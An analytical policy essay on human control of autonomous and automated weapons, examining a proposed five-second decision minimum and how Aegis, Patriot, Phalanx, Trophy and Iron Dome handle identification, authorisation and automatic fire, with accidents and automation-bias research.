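In 2026 ARI proposed that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement if a mission made that necessary, but would have to notify Congress. The minimum would apply by default to lethal decisions that are not time-critical and concern people or platforms, such as vehicles and ships. It would not apply to systems that engage inbound munitions, such as the vehicle protection systems Trophy and Iron Fist, or defences against rockets, artillery and mortars.

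A delay alone does not determine whether the weapon fires if the officer is still undecided when the delay ends. ARI apparently intends to require affirmative consent, because it wants the legal baseline to be semi-autonomous operation, in which the system waits for a person's approval. If Congress required only the delay, a weapon that counted down from five and then fired without approval could comply.

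ARI calls five seconds a conservative minimum. It considers three seconds the least time needed for any awareness, and seven the point after which the gains diminish. Its main source is *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), a laboratory study in which 34 people watched animated motorway scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each scene, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and said how fast each was moving relative to their own.

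Participants' accuracy about the number and position of cars levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20. Three seconds was enough for them to put cars in roughly the right lanes, and was also the shortest time anyone took to feel ready to drive in a pilot test of seven people. Neither result shows that someone could judge a possible target in five seconds. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, a driving simulator experiment that Lu and colleagues cite, found that drivers needed at least 8 seconds' notice to detect a hidden hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along.

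Lu and colleagues decline to recommend a general minimum time, because the time needed depends so much on how complex the traffic is. They also warn that their results may be too low, because their participants were young people at an engineering university who were already watching the screen and knew what they would have to report.

The evidence for an upper limit is weaker. ARI says that delays of about ten seconds made it harder to identify targets in combat research, and concludes that a longer wait can do real harm. It cites an experiment that Bryant and Smith published in 2011 as *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*. In their simulation, 24 people playing infantry soldiers used a handheld display that showed where friendly soldiers were. When the display lagged ten seconds behind the soldiers' movements, participants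 shot at more friends, even if they knew about the lag, but hit about as many enemies as before. The experiment tested the effect of outdated information, so it is not evidence of whether ten seconds is too long to think.

ARI also cites one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft, in which it says the operator had less than ten seconds. It acknowledges that this does not prove a five-second minimum would have prevented the accident. The example counts against choosing five seconds, because if a trained operator with nearly ten could not exercise real control, as ARI argues, one with five is unlikely to do better.

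Five seconds is therefore hard to justify as the time a person needs to understand an engagement, but easier to defend as a guard against instant approval. ARI says that operators also need training, well-designed displays and a command culture that encourages them to question the machine. The delay would hardly hamper most attacks on vehicles or buildings. But commanders and courts might treat any click after five seconds as proof of human judgement. A minimum that rose with the number of civilians nearby or the difficulty of identifying the target would fit the evidence better. ARI would allow the armed services to set longer periods but would not require them to.

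The exclusion for inbound munitions makes sense because of timing. In the worked example of a missile flying at 1,000 metres per second, a compulsory five-second wait would reduce the maximum intercept distance from about 9.6 km to 7.4 km. The same wait would make defence against an anti-tank rocket impossible.

But the exclusion depends on the same identification that the human is supposed to check. If a computer mistakes an airliner for an inbound missile, the exclusion will apply and the officer will not get the five seconds. Congress could reduce this risk by tying the exclusion to where and when crews use a system, as well as to what the system is designed to shoot at. Attack drones are also hard to classify, because a drone that explodes on its target is both an aircraft and a munition.

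### Judgement before the final second

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, left open how far a person can be from an act, in distance or time, and still control it. Wesley and Poynton think the gap in time can be considerable. They were responding to a House bill on autonomous weapons and feared that Congress or the Pentagon might turn it into a rigid requirement for real-time approval.

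Wesley and Poynton imagine a commander who authorises an autonomous system to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour. The commander sets the area's boundaries, the rules of engagement, the characteristics of a valid target, the confidence level the system must reach, and the procedures for aborting. The system records everything it does. Wesley and Poynton argue that human judgement has already determined where, when and against whom the system may use force, and they question whether another person must repeat that judgement by clicking "approve" in the final second.

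They argue in part that the person who clicks may be less accurate than the machine. They cite a retired general's recollection that a young soldier could qualify as a tank gunner by correctly identifying 80 per cent of vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 per cent on recognition tasks. These figures don't come from a direct comparison, and recognising a tank is only part of deciding whether an attack on it is lawful. An accurate machine can also make many mistakes where enemy vehicles are rare. If it were 98.8 per cent accurate for every kind of vehicle, but only one vehicle in 100 belonged to the enemy, more than half of the vehicles it identified as the enemy's would not be. The commander's choice of area could therefore prevent more mistakes than a better algorithm.

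Wesley and Poynton would require commanders to keep the ability to supervise and end operations, with the strictest requirements for direct human review in populated areas or when a system selects people as targets. They would also ban systems whose actions nobody can predict, audit or reconstruct. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) proposed a more formal way to match control to risk. Their "if-then" rules would set how much human control the law requires for each use, based on the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task.

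A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, also places judgement before the operation. It says commanders can deliberate at that stage with full information and no time pressure. They do have more time then, but they can't have full information because they don't yet know which objects will appear.

The most serious objection to advance authorisation is that circumstances may change after the commander has given it. SIPRI (2020), a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the ICRC are concerned that autonomy puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences. In Wesley and Poynton's example, the armoured vehicles' crews might try to surrender after 40 minutes, or fleeing civilians might start driving among the vehicles. The commander's judgement could then be wrong before the hour ended, even if it was sound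 when the hour began.

The risk grows with the length of the authorisation. If unexpected civilian aircraft enter an area at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that at least one enters within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). If one enters every ten hours on average, the chance is about 0.03 per cent over ten seconds, 9.5 per cent over an hour, and 91 per cent over a day. When an officer switches on automatic fire as a missile appears, the judgement behind that decision has almost no time to become outdated, but it has hours to do so if the officer leaves automatic fire on overnight.

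A commander who authorises fire at incoming missiles has fewer changes to anticipate than one who authorises attacks on vehicles with people inside. A missile cannot surrender and remains a military object throughout its flight, although what else is in the sky can change.

Armies already use weapons they can't recall. McFarland (2022), in *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks*, notes that some treaty provisions suggest a high standard for the ability to intervene, but that states often tolerate less in practice. Some missiles can't be steered after launch, and mines may lie unsupervised for long periods. The precedent is more persuasive for a missile that flies for a minute than for a weapon that searches for an hour. Mines are a poor model for either, because they harm civilians long after a battle, when the authorisation to use them is out of date.

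Commanders can protect against some changes by writing them into the conditions of the authorisation, for example by making the system hold fire if a civil aircraft signal appears. This works only for changes that they foresee and the sensors can detect. For the rest, someone has to keep watching the wider situation and withdraw the authorisation when it no longer fits. That person may be too slow to stop a particular shot, but can notice over several minutes that airliners have started using a new route and switch off automatic fire before the next attack.

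## Automatic modes in Aegis and Patriot

Aegis on warships and Patriot on land let commanders authorise fire in advance and leave the individual shots to a computer. In *Maritime Security Dialogue*, an interview by the Washington think tank CSIS, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan says the US Navy developed Aegis because it expected Soviet warships and bombers to fire many anti-ship missiles at a carrier group almost simultaneously. Failed live firings in the 1960s had helped convince the Navy that its older weapons could not handle such an attack.

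### How an Aegis crew writes its rules

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Naval War College paper, describes Aegis "doctrine statements" as if-then rules that an operator enters at a console. The "if" part can refer to a track's range, bearing, altitude, speed and course, whether it is approaching, and how close it will pass. It can also refer to the track's category (air, surface or underwater), its identity, and its response to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer in code. The "then" part may only label the track, or it may fire a missile.

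Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Aegis with Patriot in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They list several kinds of doctrine statement that never fire a weapon. IFF doctrine automatically challenges aircraft within a set area, identification doctrine labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile, and drop-track doctrine removes clutter from the screen. These statements can still affect who gets shot at, because a firing rule may depend on a track's label.

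Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of the threats it is likely to meet and writes doctrine statements to match. The crew should revise these statements when the ship moves to another region. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a ship arriving in a new area first runs with its radar and doctrine on and its weapons off, so that sailors can see how the rules respond to local traffic. This rehearsal is sensible, but as Scharre notes, it tests the rules only against peacetime traffic.

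On a cruiser, the combat systems coordinator enters the statements and switches them on and off. The captain decides whether to fire and can delegate some of this responsibility to the tactical action officer.

### From manual fire to Auto-Special

Aegis has four settings for firing its main air-defence weapon, the Standard Missile (SM).

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
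| Manual | Displays the track and carries out the crew's instructions | Chooses the target, works through the firing solution and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the firing solution | Completes the solution and fires |
| Auto SM | Picks out threatening targets and readies the missiles | Presses the fire button |
| Auto-Special | Picks out targets that meet the rules and fires | Watches, and can stop the engagement |

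The first three settings require affirmative consent. Auto-Special relies on advance authorisation, with a veto if there is time for one.

Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its autonomy policy, watched a crew demonstrate all four settings on simulated targets. The manual shot took less than a minute, and Semi-Auto took less than half as long. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds. In the earlier example, a crew that needed 50 seconds to fire manually could stop the slower missile, which left them 63 seconds, but not the faster one, which left them 10.

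Even in Auto-Special, nothing could fire until the tactical action officer turned a key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, from red to green. He turned it back to red as soon as the missile launched. In the last run, the crew let the computer fire and then destroyed the missile in flight by pressing a button.

Turning the key in effect approves every track that matches the rules until someone turns it back. In the demonstration, only one track matched, and everyone in the room was watching it, but in a large raid there could be dozens. The abort button helps only if the crew discovers a mistake while the missile is in the air. At an average of 800 metres per second, a missile takes about 19 seconds to reach a target 15 km away.

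Montgomery describes the key as part of a deliberate break the Navy puts between the computer's recommendation and the shot. The Aegis operators she interviewed explained the break by saying that lethal force was the captain's responsibility and that they did not trust the system enough to let it fire on its own. They found it hard to predict how doctrine statements would interact, and they knew that clutter and atmospheric conditions can cause radar errors. The radar's error rate is classified, so outsiders can't judge whether the crews trust it too little.

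Montgomery thinks the break is becoming dangerous. She opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer Nitze in the South China Sea. The key is off for a peacetime mission, the crew has less than five seconds left when the general alarm sounds, and the ship is lost. A crew can avoid this by turning the key earlier, but that raises the risk of a wrongful shot on what may turn out to be an ordinary day.

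### A missile and an airliner under the same rule

The following invented statement uses the kinds of criteria that Montgomery lists:

*If an air track is within 30 km, lies between north and east of the ship, is below 100 metres, is faster than 250 metres per second and will pass within 2 km, and if it has no friendly or neutral identity and gives no valid IFF reply, fire.*

Suppose two objects approach the ship. One is the slower missile from the earlier case, six seconds after it crossed the horizon. The other is an off-course airliner with a broken transponder, descending toward an airport beyond the ship. Its course is 3 degrees off a direct line to the ship, so it will pass 25 km × sin 3°, or about 1.3 km, away.

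| Condition | Missile | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Air track within 30 km | Yes (25.8 km) | Yes (25 km) |
| Between north and east | Yes | Yes |
| Below 100 m | Yes (5 m) | No (3,000 m) |
| Faster than 250 m/s | Yes (300 m/s) | No (150 m/s) |
| Will pass within 2 km | Yes (0 km) | Yes (1.3 km) |
| No friendly or neutral identity, no IFF reply | Yes | Yes |

In Auto-Special with the key at green, the computer fires at the missile almost immediately, and an interceptor averaging 800 metres per second meets it nearly 19 km from the ship. If the crew took 50 seconds to fire manually, the interceptor would meet the missile about 8 km away.

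The computer does not fire at the airliner, although the airliner meets four of the six conditions. The crew could still shoot it down manually, as the crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes did in 1988 after mistaking an airliner for a fighter. Scharre thinks a computer following well-written doctrine would have held fire in that case.

This statement would also exclude a missile diving from high altitude, like the ones in Montgomery's story. To cover such missiles, the crew could add a second statement with no altitude limit and a minimum speed of 600 metres per second. The airliner would meet every condition except speed. It flies at a quarter of the minimum, so an ordinary measurement error would not make the computer fire, but the computer might fire if it confused the airliner's track with that of a much faster object. If the crew lowered the minimum speed to catch slower diving missiles,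 the airliner's margin of safety would shrink.

### Patriot's separate settings for identification and fire

Patriot has one setting for identifying targets and another for firing at them. The US Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes the early version, which could not yet engage ballistic missiles. A battery's crew fought from a cabin on a truck, with an officer and an enlisted operator at two consoles. The person at one console started and monitored engagements, and the person at the other made sure the battery did not shoot at friendly aircraft. A third soldier ran the communications. A battalion command post coordinated up to six batteries.

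The crew selected the engagement mode according to the unit's standing procedures. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranked the threats in a queue and an operator pressed a button to engage each one. In automatic mode, the computer engaged the queued threats itself and could skip a target it could not engage yet. Operators could override the computer or switch off the radar, which destroyed any missiles in flight but also lost every track.

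With manual identification, every track stayed unknown until somebody labelled it. With automatic identification, the computer kept a score for each track. It added points for friendly signs, such as keeping to a safe corridor, and subtracted them for hostile ones, such as entering a prohibited area or jamming the radar. The crew could choose between sets of point values for peacetime, increased alert and war, but could not change the values, which the Army kept secret. A valid reply to a military IFF challenge called Mode 4 identified the track as a friend whatever its score. Airliners do not carry Mode 4 equipment, so their identification depended on the score or on an operator.

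Higher command also set a weapons control status for all or part of the area. The table shows when the computer could fire in automatic mode.

| Status | Friendly track | Unknown track | Hostile track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | No | No | No |
| Weapons tight | No | No | Yes |
| Weapons free | No | Yes | Yes |

An airliner that left its corridor with a broken transponder might lose enough points to be classified as unknown. The system could then fire on it automatically under weapons free but not under weapons tight, so the officer who chose the status could decide what happened to the airliner before it appeared.

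Under these rules, a crew could combine automatic fire with manual identification. Under weapons tight, the computer would wait for a person to label a track hostile, then fire without further approval. A person would still judge each track, but one step before the shot. The Army preferred automatic identification, which it considered faster and more consistent, and which left operators free for unusual cases. If both identification and fire were automatic, the system could take a track from detection to interception without anyone judging it.

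### Why ballistic missiles get different treatment

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He recounts that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard could run almost alone because few other objects were likely to be there and because commanders would accept high risks in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. Hawley took part in early studies that found its rules too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that they handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

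Upgrades from 1988 onward allowed Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. The crews switched to automatic mode because, according to Hawley, such engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. Kahn and colleagues report that Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

Automatic fire is easier to justify against ballistic missiles than against aircraft because airliners don't fly ballistic trajectories. But that justification depends on the track being real and the computer classifying it correctly. Montgomery quotes Robert Riggs, a reporter who accompanied a Patriot unit in Iraq in 2003 and described screens that showed nonexistent missiles and labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. She also cites a Pentagon advisory board's finding that in the first 30 days of the war, Patriot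 engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced about nine false missiles, as many as the real ones Patriot engaged.

Accounts differ about which mode Patriot was in when it shot down the two friendly aircraft in that war. Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic operation. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. If they are right, a rule requiring human approval was in force during those incidents and did not prevent them.

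### Army and Navy habits

Kahn and colleagues study automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much, even when evidence contradicts it. They compare the two services because they have such similar equipment but trained people to use it differently.

They find that the Army relied more on automation than the Navy did. Army guidance made automatic fire the default, training consisted largely of rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. In the Navy, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the IFF equipment might be faulty.

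That warning is weaker evidence of caution than it seems, because the same passage advised crews to send as many air units as possible to an aircraft that did not answer, but added that if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A service can prefer human decisions and still teach people to shoot when in doubt. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the Navy's approach did not prevent the Vincennes disaster, in which Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft but the crew reported a descending military one.

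In interviews with Scharre, Hawley said the Navy has a better record because Aegis crews use their system every day on ships around the world, and so find out how good they are. He also pointed to the Navy's heavy spending on training after 1988 and its senior officers' fear of another incident like the Vincennes shootdown. Patriot crews, he said, spend much of their time watching screens on which little happens, and the Army judges their commanders by how many trained crews they have ready, which discourages difficult tests.

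Scharre wrote in 2018 that nearly 30 years had passed without a similar Aegis accident. In December 2024, however, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea. Scharre had warned that the Navy's peacetime record might not carry over to war, when crews face conditions their daily experience has not prepared them for. The comparison involves only two organisations and a handful of accidents, and Patriot in 2003 had far more friendly aircraft around it than most warships ever do. The comparison therefore supports the claim that training and habits matter, but can't show how much.

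### Why Hawley became less optimistic

Hawley writes that he was once more hopeful about people supervising automated weapons, and his disappointment is partly with the Army. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known problems of automation in air defence and urged caution about Patriot's automatic mode, without success. After the 1991 war, the Army shortened training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews. In 2004 the general in charge of its air-defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An investigator of the 2003 shootdowns later told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

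The Army came to accept that the system could be wrong, added oversight of engagement decisions, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley says it did not lengthen training substantially, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

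Hawley's deeper objection is that people are bad at supervising automated systems. An operator must stay alert for hours while nothing happens, then understand a complicated situation and intervene within moments. Automation removes the routine work that kept operators' skills fresh and leaves them the difficult cases, which require deeper knowledge of the system than manual operation did. Simulators are of limited help because it is hard to train people for extreme situations. Hawley concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be. In his experience, officials consider the requirement for "positive human control" satisfied if somebody is sitting at the console.

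He wants to keep automatic modes, because a large ballistic missile raid could overwhelm people who tried to approve each shot, and operators who interfere too much can also cause a defence to fail. He wants crews to use hard cases to learn when to trust the system, and developers to test designs with users early enough to change the designs.

Hawley's evidence comes mainly from one system and one army, and he was an insider whose advice the Army ignored. The general findings about vigilance also apply to sailors, though. Aegis crews deal with this by keeping the key at red most of the time, so that nobody has to spend hours watching for a wrongful automatic shot, but they still have to notice an attack in time to turn the key.

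### What is known about present use

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) still lists Aegis and Patriot among the fielded systems with automatic modes, and US policy permits their use. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, agrees with Work that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, updated in 2023, does not require a human in the loop. The break before firing that Montgomery describes is therefore a Navy practice, which the Navy could relax without a change to the directive.

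It is much less clear how often crews use the automatic modes. Public evidence does not establish how often Aegis crews used Auto-Special against the missiles and drones that Houthi forces fired in the Red Sea from late 2023. The settings may also no longer work exactly as the sailors demonstrated them, since Scharre's and Montgomery's descriptions of Aegis date from 2018 and 2019. An official quoted in TWZ's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System* says that the elements of Aegis have kept their names for 40 years while their contents have changed dramatically.

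Hawley reported in 2017 that the US Air Force still had to authorize every Patriot shot, under restrictions that began after the 2003 shootdowns. He also observed that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get that permission. Unless the Air Force grants it in advance, a battery with its computer in automatic mode could still have to wait for someone elsewhere to approve the shot.

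## Close-in guns, vehicle protection and rocket defence

The crew of a tank or warship usually can't wait for permission from elsewhere once a rocket or missile is close, as a Patriot crew sometimes can, so short-range defences leave more of the engagement to the machine. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defences that can select and engage targets on their own while a person supervises. Published accounts of what that person does often contradict each other, partly because the same equipment can have several settings and writers don't always say which one they mean.

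### Vehicle protection

Trophy and Iron Fist, both Israeli designs, protect armoured vehicles by stopping a rocket or missile just before it hits. Leonardo DRS's *Trophy* (2023), a datasheet from an American supplier of the system, describes how Trophy works. Radar detects and classifies the incoming object. A computer tracks it, calculates where to intercept it and alerts the crew. If the object endangers the vehicle, the system launches a countermeasure. Trophy fires a burst of metal projectiles, while Iron Fist launches a small munition that explodes near the threat.

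According to Breaking Defense, a defence news site, the computer also has a fraction of a second to distinguish real threats from harmless objects such as bullets and birds, and it triggers the countermeasure only if the threat will probably hit the vehicle.

Nobody could approve these shots at close range, where an anti-tank rocket can arrive in half a second.

Half a second is close to the worst case, though. A guided missile fired from 2.5 km away at 250 metres per second takes ten seconds to arrive, so a designer could in principle let the crew veto the interception. The crew would have little reason to do so, because the decision depends mainly on whether the missile will hit the vehicle, and radar can determine that better than a person looking out of a hatch. The crew could make better use of the time by driving behind a building or firing back at the launcher, whose position Trophy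 calculates and reports to them.

The last human decision is therefore to switch the system on. Users can also set limits before that, since Leonardo DRS says they can define protection zones to suit different situations. Once the system is on, the crew learn about an attack at roughly the same moment as the system responds.

The main danger is to people near the vehicle. Leonardo DRS says Trophy minimises collateral damage because its countermeasure is not explosive, but the rocket it hits still carries a warhead. *Active Protection Systems (APS) Program*, a 2018 report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), says a successful interception can still cause some damage to the vehicle or injury to its crew. Soldiers and civilians outside lack the vehicle's armour. The US Army intends to use Bradley fighting vehicles with Iron Fist to support infantry on foot, according to DOT&E,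 so soldiers will often be nearby.

That danger has to be weighed against the danger without the system. A rocket that hits a tank also explodes and throws out fragments, so people beside the tank are at risk either way. Interception adds risk mainly for people in the path of the countermeasure or close to where it meets the rocket, and it may reduce the risk for others.

A false alarm has no such benefit. Leonardo DRS describes Trophy's false alarm rate as extremely low, but even a low rate can matter when many vehicles leave the system on for long periods. Suppose a system fired by mistake once every 1,000 hours of operation. A brigade with 80 tanks, each running its system for ten hours a day, would have about four mistaken shots every five days. These shots would probably hurt nobody on an open plain but might in a crowded street.

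A commander could reduce the risk to nearby infantry and civilians by switching the system off when they are close. But infantry walk beside tanks in towns largely because enemies with rocket launchers can hide nearby, and that is when the tank most needs protection. The commander can decide before entering the street, with far more than half a second to think, but has to decide for everyone who might come near the vehicle while the system is on.

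### How a naval close-in gun works

Naval close-in guns allow a few seconds to respond, rather than a fraction of a second. Phalanx, an American design from the 1970s, is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun on the same mounting as its search and tracking radars. General Dynamics and the Dutch branch of Thales jointly produced Goalkeeper, a larger 30 mm gun.

*Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars* (Martin, 2007), a presentation by a manager at the manufacturer, Raytheon, divides a Phalanx engagement into six stages: search, assign, track, recommend fire, gun fire and kill assessment. The search radar finds an object and the computer assesses whether it is a threat. The tracking radar then takes over and supplies the data for aiming. While the gun fires, the system measures how far its rounds miss the target and keeps correcting the aim. It stops firing when the computer assesses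 that the target has been destroyed.

The gun has two main modes, which differ at the "recommend fire" stage. In manual mode, the system indicates that it has found a threat, and an operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer fires without waiting for the operator, then assesses the result. The operator can work from a panel near the gun or in the ship's combat information centre.

Seaforces Online's *Goalkeeper CIWS* gives a reported time of 5.5 seconds from detection to kill against a Mach 2 missile. The gun starts engaging the missile at 1,500 metres and destroys it at 300 metres. At about 680 metres per second, the missile covers those 1,200 metres in 1.8 seconds, and in that time a gun firing 4,200 rounds a minute fires about 120 rounds. That leaves 3.7 seconds between detection and the start of the engagement. An operator who took three seconds to approve the shot would use up most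 of the time the radars and computer have to do their work.

The missile must also break up well away from the ship. According to Seaforces Online, a damaged supersonic missile may have enough momentum to hit the ship anyway, so the gun has to detonate the warhead or destroy the missile completely. If an operator fires one second late, the missile will be nearly 700 metres closer to the ship.

### Filters and the hold-fire control

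In automatic mode, the Phalanx computer uses a few simple filters to identify threats. It checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its speed falls between a minimum and a maximum, and whether it is on a course that could hit the ship or could turn onto one. The crew can adjust the speed limits within a range. A higher minimum excludes more birds and helicopters, but also more slow drones. Crews can also bar the gun from firing in certain directions, for example toward another ship.

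Unlike Aegis and Patriot, Phalanx itself doesn't use identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft flying fast and directly toward the ship can therefore pass all of Phalanx's target filters. The Aegis rule in the earlier example would spare that aircraft if it gave a valid IFF reply. Martin's diagram of the land version of Phalanx shows an identification radar as optional equipment outside the gun.

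A hold-fire control lets the operator stop the gun from shooting while its radars continue to work. This can prevent an accident if the operator knows that a friendly aircraft is about to approach, but it is much less useful once an unexpected object has passed the filters. The Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs (2015) acknowledged in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the people supervising systems such as Goalkeeper may not be able to intervene before a wrongful engagement. They can still shut the system down afterwards, which could prevent a second one.

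### Who fires the gun

The manufacturers emphasise how little human involvement the guns need. General Dynamics' brochure *Phalanx Close In Weapon System* (2024) calls Phalanx the only deployed gun of its kind "capable of completely autonomous" operation from search to kill assessment. Thales similarly says that Goalkeeper automatically handles everything from surveillance to destruction, then selects the next target. General Dynamics is a partner in both guns, and its *Goalkeeper* (2024) also describes automatic threat evaluation and prioritisation, so the claim that Phalanx is the only such gun deserves some scepticism.

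Lord Astor, speaking for the British Ministry of Defence, gave a different impression in a parliamentary answer in November 2014. He said that a human does not acquire every target for systems such as Phalanx, but that one "is required to authorise weapons release". Bode and Watts (2021) quote his answer in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems.

The statements are compatible because the brochures describe what the guns can do, while Lord Astor described British practice. But "authorise" in his answer could mean that an operator presses a button for each target, or that an officer puts the gun in automatic mode and so authorises whatever passes the filters. Only the first is affirmative consent. Bode and Watts argue that even an approval requirement can become a time-limited veto in practice when a system works at machine speed. With 3.7 seconds before the gun must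 engage, an operator asked to approve a shot may do little more than fail to object.

Whether the target has people in it also depends on the mode. Bode and Watts quote a 2020 publication by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Campaign accepted that Phalanx and Iron Dome appeared to be within the bounds of meaningful human control, partly because they target munitions rather than people. But General Dynamics lists aircraft, helicopters and small boats among the threats Phalanx can engage, and Martin's list of test targets includes a swimmer. The gun has a thermal camera that lets an operator look at such targets before firing. The Campaign's reasoning fits Phalanx much less well when it is shooting at boats than when it is shooting at missiles.

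### Accidents with Phalanx

Several accidents show how the filters and the people who rely on them can fail. In October 1989, the American amphibious ship El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell toward the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of another American ship, the Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. The computer's first shots were correct, but it made a fatal mistake at the kill-assessment stage by still treating the falling drone as a threat.

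In February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi missile approached a group of ships that included the battleship Missouri. The Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips meant to confuse the missile's radar. The Phalanx gun on the nearby frigate Jarrett was in automatic mode, and it locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit the Missouri. A British destroyer shot down the missile.

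The third accident involved a human order. On 4 June 1996, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a gunnery target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri in the Pacific, west of Hawaii. The ship's Phalanx shot down the aircraft instead of the target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft had left the gun's engagement area. The gun's filters could not correct this mistake because they don't distinguish a friendly aircraft from the target behind it.

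Failing to fire at a real threat can be worse than firing by mistake. The Phalanx on the American frigate Stark did not fire at the two Iraqi missiles that hit the ship in 1987. A ship that keeps its gun in manual mode to avoid accidents like the Jarrett's depends on a sailor noticing a missile in time.

On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a cruise missile that Houthi forces had fired over the Red Sea. US officials told CNN that the missile had come within about a mile of the ship. American destroyers had usually stopped such missiles at eight miles or more. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers the last mile in a little over five seconds. The officials' account did not make clear whether the gun was in automatic mode or a sailor fired it. Five seconds might be enough for a sailor to fire if they had been following the missile and were waiting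 for the gun's recommendation.

Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for a US Navy research centre, that the Navy created these guns to respond automatically, faster than humans can react. The Gravely's crew may have needed that speed, but they could also use the time before the missile reached the last mile to get the gun ready and check what lay behind the target.

### Iron Dome's predicted impact point

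Rocket and mortar defence usually gives people more time than naval guns do, and it can use the target's path to rule out many shots. Iron Dome, which Israel has used since 2011, launches small guided missiles at rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, but it doesn't try to stop all of them.

Its radar follows a rocket after launch and measures its position and velocity. Once the motor has burned out, the rocket coasts, and a computer can estimate where it will land. If air resistance is ignored, the remaining flight time t and the remaining distance x are:

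t = [w + √(w² + 2gh)]/g

x = u × t

Here h is the rocket's height above the ground, w its upward speed, u its horizontal speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. A rocket that is 1,000 metres up, climbing at 200 metres per second and moving forward at 200 metres per second will land in about 45 seconds, about 9.1 km further on. The real calculation has to include drag and wind, and the computer can improve the estimate as the radar collects more measurements.

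The computer then compares the predicted impact point with a map of the areas that Iron Dome defends. The system prepares to intercept a rocket if it is heading for a town, but lets it fall if it is heading for an empty field. In the fighting of November 2012, the Israeli military counted about 1,500 rockets from Gaza. About 875 fell in open areas, Iron Dome intercepted 421, and 58 hit built-up areas.

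Small prediction errors matter near the edge of a defended area. If the radar measured the horizontal speed in the example 1 per cent too low, the rocket would land about 90 metres beyond the predicted point. A sensible commander would therefore add a margin around each town. With a narrow margin, a rocket will occasionally hit a house, but widening it wastes interceptors on rockets that would have landed harmlessly.

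### What Iron Dome's operators decide

The most important human decision may be which places to defend. Ajey Lele, a retired Indian Air Force officer, told an ICRC expert meeting in 2016 that Iron Dome can intercept only targets that its configuration treats as high-priority threats. People choose that configuration, and their choices can lead to deaths even if no one fires a wrongful shot. In July 2014, a rocket killed a man in a Bedouin community in Israel's Negev desert. Civil rights lawyers asked Israel's Supreme Court to order better protection for such communities, arguing that the authorities treated them as open ground.

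A setting can also be too sensitive. On 25 March 2018, Iron Dome launched about 20 interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza when no rocket was in the air. The mistake also set off sirens. The Israeli military attributed the launches to the sensitivity of the system's settings.

What operators do after Iron Dome recommends a shot is harder to establish. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012, in a passage that Bode and Watts quote, that human involvement in such systems, "when it exists at all", means accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds. Lele called Iron Dome fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said in 2020 that it offers an opportunity for a human override. These accounts differ on what happens if the operator does nothing, because a system that needs the operator's consent would not fire, while one that gives the operator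 only a veto would.
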